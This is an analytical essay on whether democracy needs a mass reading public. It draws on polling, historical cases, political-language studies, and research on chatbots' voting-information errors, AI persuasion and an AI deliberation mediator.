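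The table also counts against the medium having made the difference. Network and cable news are both television, yet Biden won the network audience by 20 points and lost the cable audience by 8. The question also covered only where people got news about the candidates, so it doesn't show whether they read anything long. Gentzkow and colleagues studied newspaper openings and closures and found no evidence that a partisan paper moved votes to its party.

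In the poll, not voting seems to go with ignoring politics much more closely than with preferring a screen to a newspaper. NBC News' *Poll*, an article about the results, reports that 9 percent of people who had voted in both 2020 and 2022 didn't follow political news, compared with 27 percent of those who had voted in neither. People who mainly used traditional news made up 59 percent of the regular voters, only slightly more than their 54 percent share of the whole sample.

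### Simpler speeches

Political speech has become simpler by some measures. Readability formulas, which mostly measure the length of words and sentences, rate nineteenth-century presidents' annual messages to Congress as much harder to read than recent ones. However, presidents from Thomas Jefferson to William Howard Taft sent the message in writing, while most of their successors have delivered it as a speech, later to a radio and television audience. Kenneth Benoit, Kevin Munger and Arthur Spirling found that most of the simplification came from shorter sentences rather than easier words.

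Speech can also become simpler because democracy is expanding, and few people would call that a democratic decline. In 1867 Britain's Second Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, and the new voters were generally poorer and less educated. Spirling (2016) analysed more than half a million parliamentary speeches and found that cabinet ministers, who had most reason to court these voters, began to speak more simply than other MPs.

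Simple language can leave voters better informed. Daniel Bischof and Roman Senninger (2018) studied party manifestos in Germany and Austria. Populist parties wrote more simply than others, as Marriott would expect, but voters were better at placing a party on the political spectrum when its manifesto was simple.

More worryingly, speeches in the US Congress have moved away from the language of evidence since the mid-1970s. Segun Aroyehun and colleagues (2025) found this by comparing language close to words such as "fact" and "proof" with language close to words such as "guess" and "believe" in eight million speeches from 1879 to 2022. Since the mid-1970s Congress has also passed fewer laws, the parties have moved further apart and incomes have become more unequal. These trends all ran in one direction for decades, so it's hard to tell which caused which. The shift in language also began about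 thirty years before smartphones, and cable television and new campaign methods were changing Congress at the time.

Henry Oliver questions in The Common Reader whether sophisticated speech produces good government. Marriott observes that British MPs in the 1970s used longer words and made more complex speeches. Oliver replies that the decade was among the worst for British government, with mistakes that did lasting damage. He adds that the books past Labour MPs famously read included very little economics.

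### Democracies without readers

Athens is the standard counterexample to the claim that democracy needs widespread literacy. Up to 6,000 citizens at a time listened to speeches on a hillside and then voted on war, taxes and treaties. William Harris argued in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that only a minority of Athenians could read. But Athens excluded women and slaves, and its citizens learned how the state worked by serving on juries and on a council chosen by lot. Modern voters don't sit in an assembly with ministers, where they could question them about a 300-page bill.

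India is a harder case for Marriott because it's a large modern state. According to its 1951 census, about 18 percent of people could read. Over the following months India held its first general election, with party symbols on the ballot boxes so voters didn't need to read names, and nearly half the electorate voted. Indira Gandhi later suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents, and in 1977 voters removed her. Most Indians still couldn't read, but they didn't need a long text to know what her government had done to them.

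India's founders were mostly lawyers and great readers, and they wrote one of the world's longest constitutions. India therefore fits Oliver's suggestion that liberal institutions may need only a minority of serious readers, rather than the claim that a democracy needs a mass reading public.

The existence of literate dictatorships is a weaker objection to Marriott's argument. Almost every German adult could read in July 1932, when 37 percent of voters chose the Nazis, and the Soviet Union taught tens of millions of people to read while it imprisoned writers. These cases show that reading doesn't guarantee freedom, but Marriott calls print necessary but not sufficient. They also show that a government can use mass reading for propaganda, so a reading campaign alone may not protect democracy.

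Oliver's other historical examples also weaken the case for a link between literacy and democracy. He cites research by Andrew Hobbs showing that literacy fell in Lancashire between the 1750s and the 1830s, because cotton mills needed few workers who could read and the towns outgrew their schools. Yet the county became a centre of the campaign for the vote. In 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to hear speeches demanding reform, and cavalry charged the crowd in what became known as Peterloo. Print still mattered there, since people read radical newspapers aloud to those who couldn't read them.

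In Spain, by contrast, populism grew while reading became more common. Oliver quotes a publishers' survey in which the share of Spaniards who read for pleasure has risen every year since 2017, to a record 66 percent in 2025. During those years the populist party Vox grew from almost nothing to 15 percent of the vote in November 2019. Publishers have an interest in good news about reading, and one country proves little, but a theory that links populism to the end of reading should be able to explain this case.

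### Did democracy decline first?

John Livesey's review of Marriott's book in Jacobin, *Literacy Is Another Casualty of the Decline of Democracy* (2026), reverses the argument. He thinks mass literacy was a by-product of the twentieth century's struggles for mass democracy. In his view, elites have since regained control of public life, and people have lost interest in the hollow culture that money and power produce. If that is right, reading campaigns treat a symptom, and people will read about politics again when they have more power over it.

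The timing is evidence against the first part of this account. Oliver puts literacy in England at about 80 percent by 1870, when most men and all women still could not vote in national elections. Agustina Paglayan (2021) studied 109 countries over 200 years and found that, on average, state-run primary schools appeared almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of countries, most children already had access to a primary school when democracy arrived. Autocrats often built those schools to teach loyalty.

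Livesey may mean something broader than basic literacy, such as a culture in which workers read history and economics because they expected to use them. Trade unions and political parties did run libraries and classes, and many have shrunk. This version of the claim is plausible but hard to test, because unions, newspapers and party membership declined together.

Neither theory explains northern Europe well. Teenagers' reading scores have fallen especially far in the Netherlands, Norway and Finland, yet these countries are still among the world's most secure democracies. Livesey would expect democracy to have weakened there first. Marriott could reply that most of those teenagers have only just started voting or can't vote yet.

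### Chatbots as voting advisers

Oliver thinks AI could soften the effects of a decline in reading. People who couldn't read once got the news from others who read it aloud, and chatbots could do something similar. He describes today's systems as reliably "liberal Enlightenment" in outlook, so people who rely on them might absorb values that Marriott thinks only reading can transmit.

Americans have begun to use chatbots for political information, though estimates vary with the question. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an October survey, 21 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the midterm elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May survey in which 15 percent of voters thought they were likely to learn about candidates from a chatbot, compared with 68 percent for news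 articles and 62 percent for conversations with friends, family or colleagues. Most people who use AI for politics will probably combine it with other sources.

McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 percent of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9 percent of answers contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. If errors were independent, a voter who asked three questions would have about a one in six chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.941³).

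The risk of a wrong or outdated answer depended mostly on the chatbot. It was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test says it got comparable results on the web.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a test in which the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. In 48 percent of cases the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. Many errors came from websites that also seemed to have used AI, so a voter who followed the link could have found the same mistake there.

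A weak reader could check most of these facts on an official website in a few minutes. Checking a chatbot's account of what a tax plan would do takes far more reading, and nobody has tested those answers on the same scale.

Chatbots can also argue against conspiracy theories. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model that answered their specific reasons. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This supports Oliver's view, since the model brought evidence to people who might never have read a book on the subject.

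The same ability can mislead people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive methods led models to pack their answers with factual claims, but also made those claims less accurate. On this evidence, the liberal outlook that reassures Oliver depends on how companies train and instruct their models.

### An AI mediator

AI may be more useful for helping people find what they agree on. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine. The members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a public question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose one statement. The participants then criticised it,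 and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. The groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to minority objections. The experiments involved 5,734 people in all, and the results held up in an online citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

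The system did only modestly better than the human mediators, who were ordinary participants without professional training. It also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Habermas might not recognise the participants as a public in his sense, because they wrote to a machine and read its replies but never argued with each other.

In a later study, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) told 1,850 people in Germany about public discussions run either by people or with the help of AI. Those who heard about the AI version were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. The gap depended on people's attitudes to AI, and the researchers warn of a new divide in who takes part, separate from the familiar one based on education.

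The mediator has a large advantage over a chatbot that summarises a law, because its statements are short and participants can judge whether their own opinion is in them without having read anything else.

### If only a few people can check

Voters already leave most of the checking to others. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated proposals to change car and other insurance. Arthur Lupia (1994) found that voters who knew little about the proposals except which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like people who had studied them. This is encouraging for a society with few serious readers, but the shortcut worked because somebody had read the proposals, competing groups had taken public positions on them, and voters knew what each group wanted.

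AI could weaken those conditions by making political information private. Suppose one person in twenty could spot a particular error. If it appears in a leaflet that 100 people read, there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one of them could spot it (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If a chatbot makes the error in a conversation with one person, the chance is 5 percent.

Checkers also need other people to believe them. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), about six in ten American adults said they were very likely to consider information factual if it was based on data, but only about half said so if scientists had verified it. If the remaining readers lean as heavily to one party as the newspaper readers in the NBC poll did, the other party's voters may dismiss the readers' corrections as campaigning. Treating non-readers as unfit to judge also has an ugly history. Southern US states used literacy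 tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

Organised testing can replace some of the lost scrutiny. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services and found large differences between the English and Spanish answers, which no individual reader could have noticed. But the project covered 63 closely fought races for Congress and governor. Someone who asks a chatbot about a county judge or a school board may be the only person who ever sees the answer.
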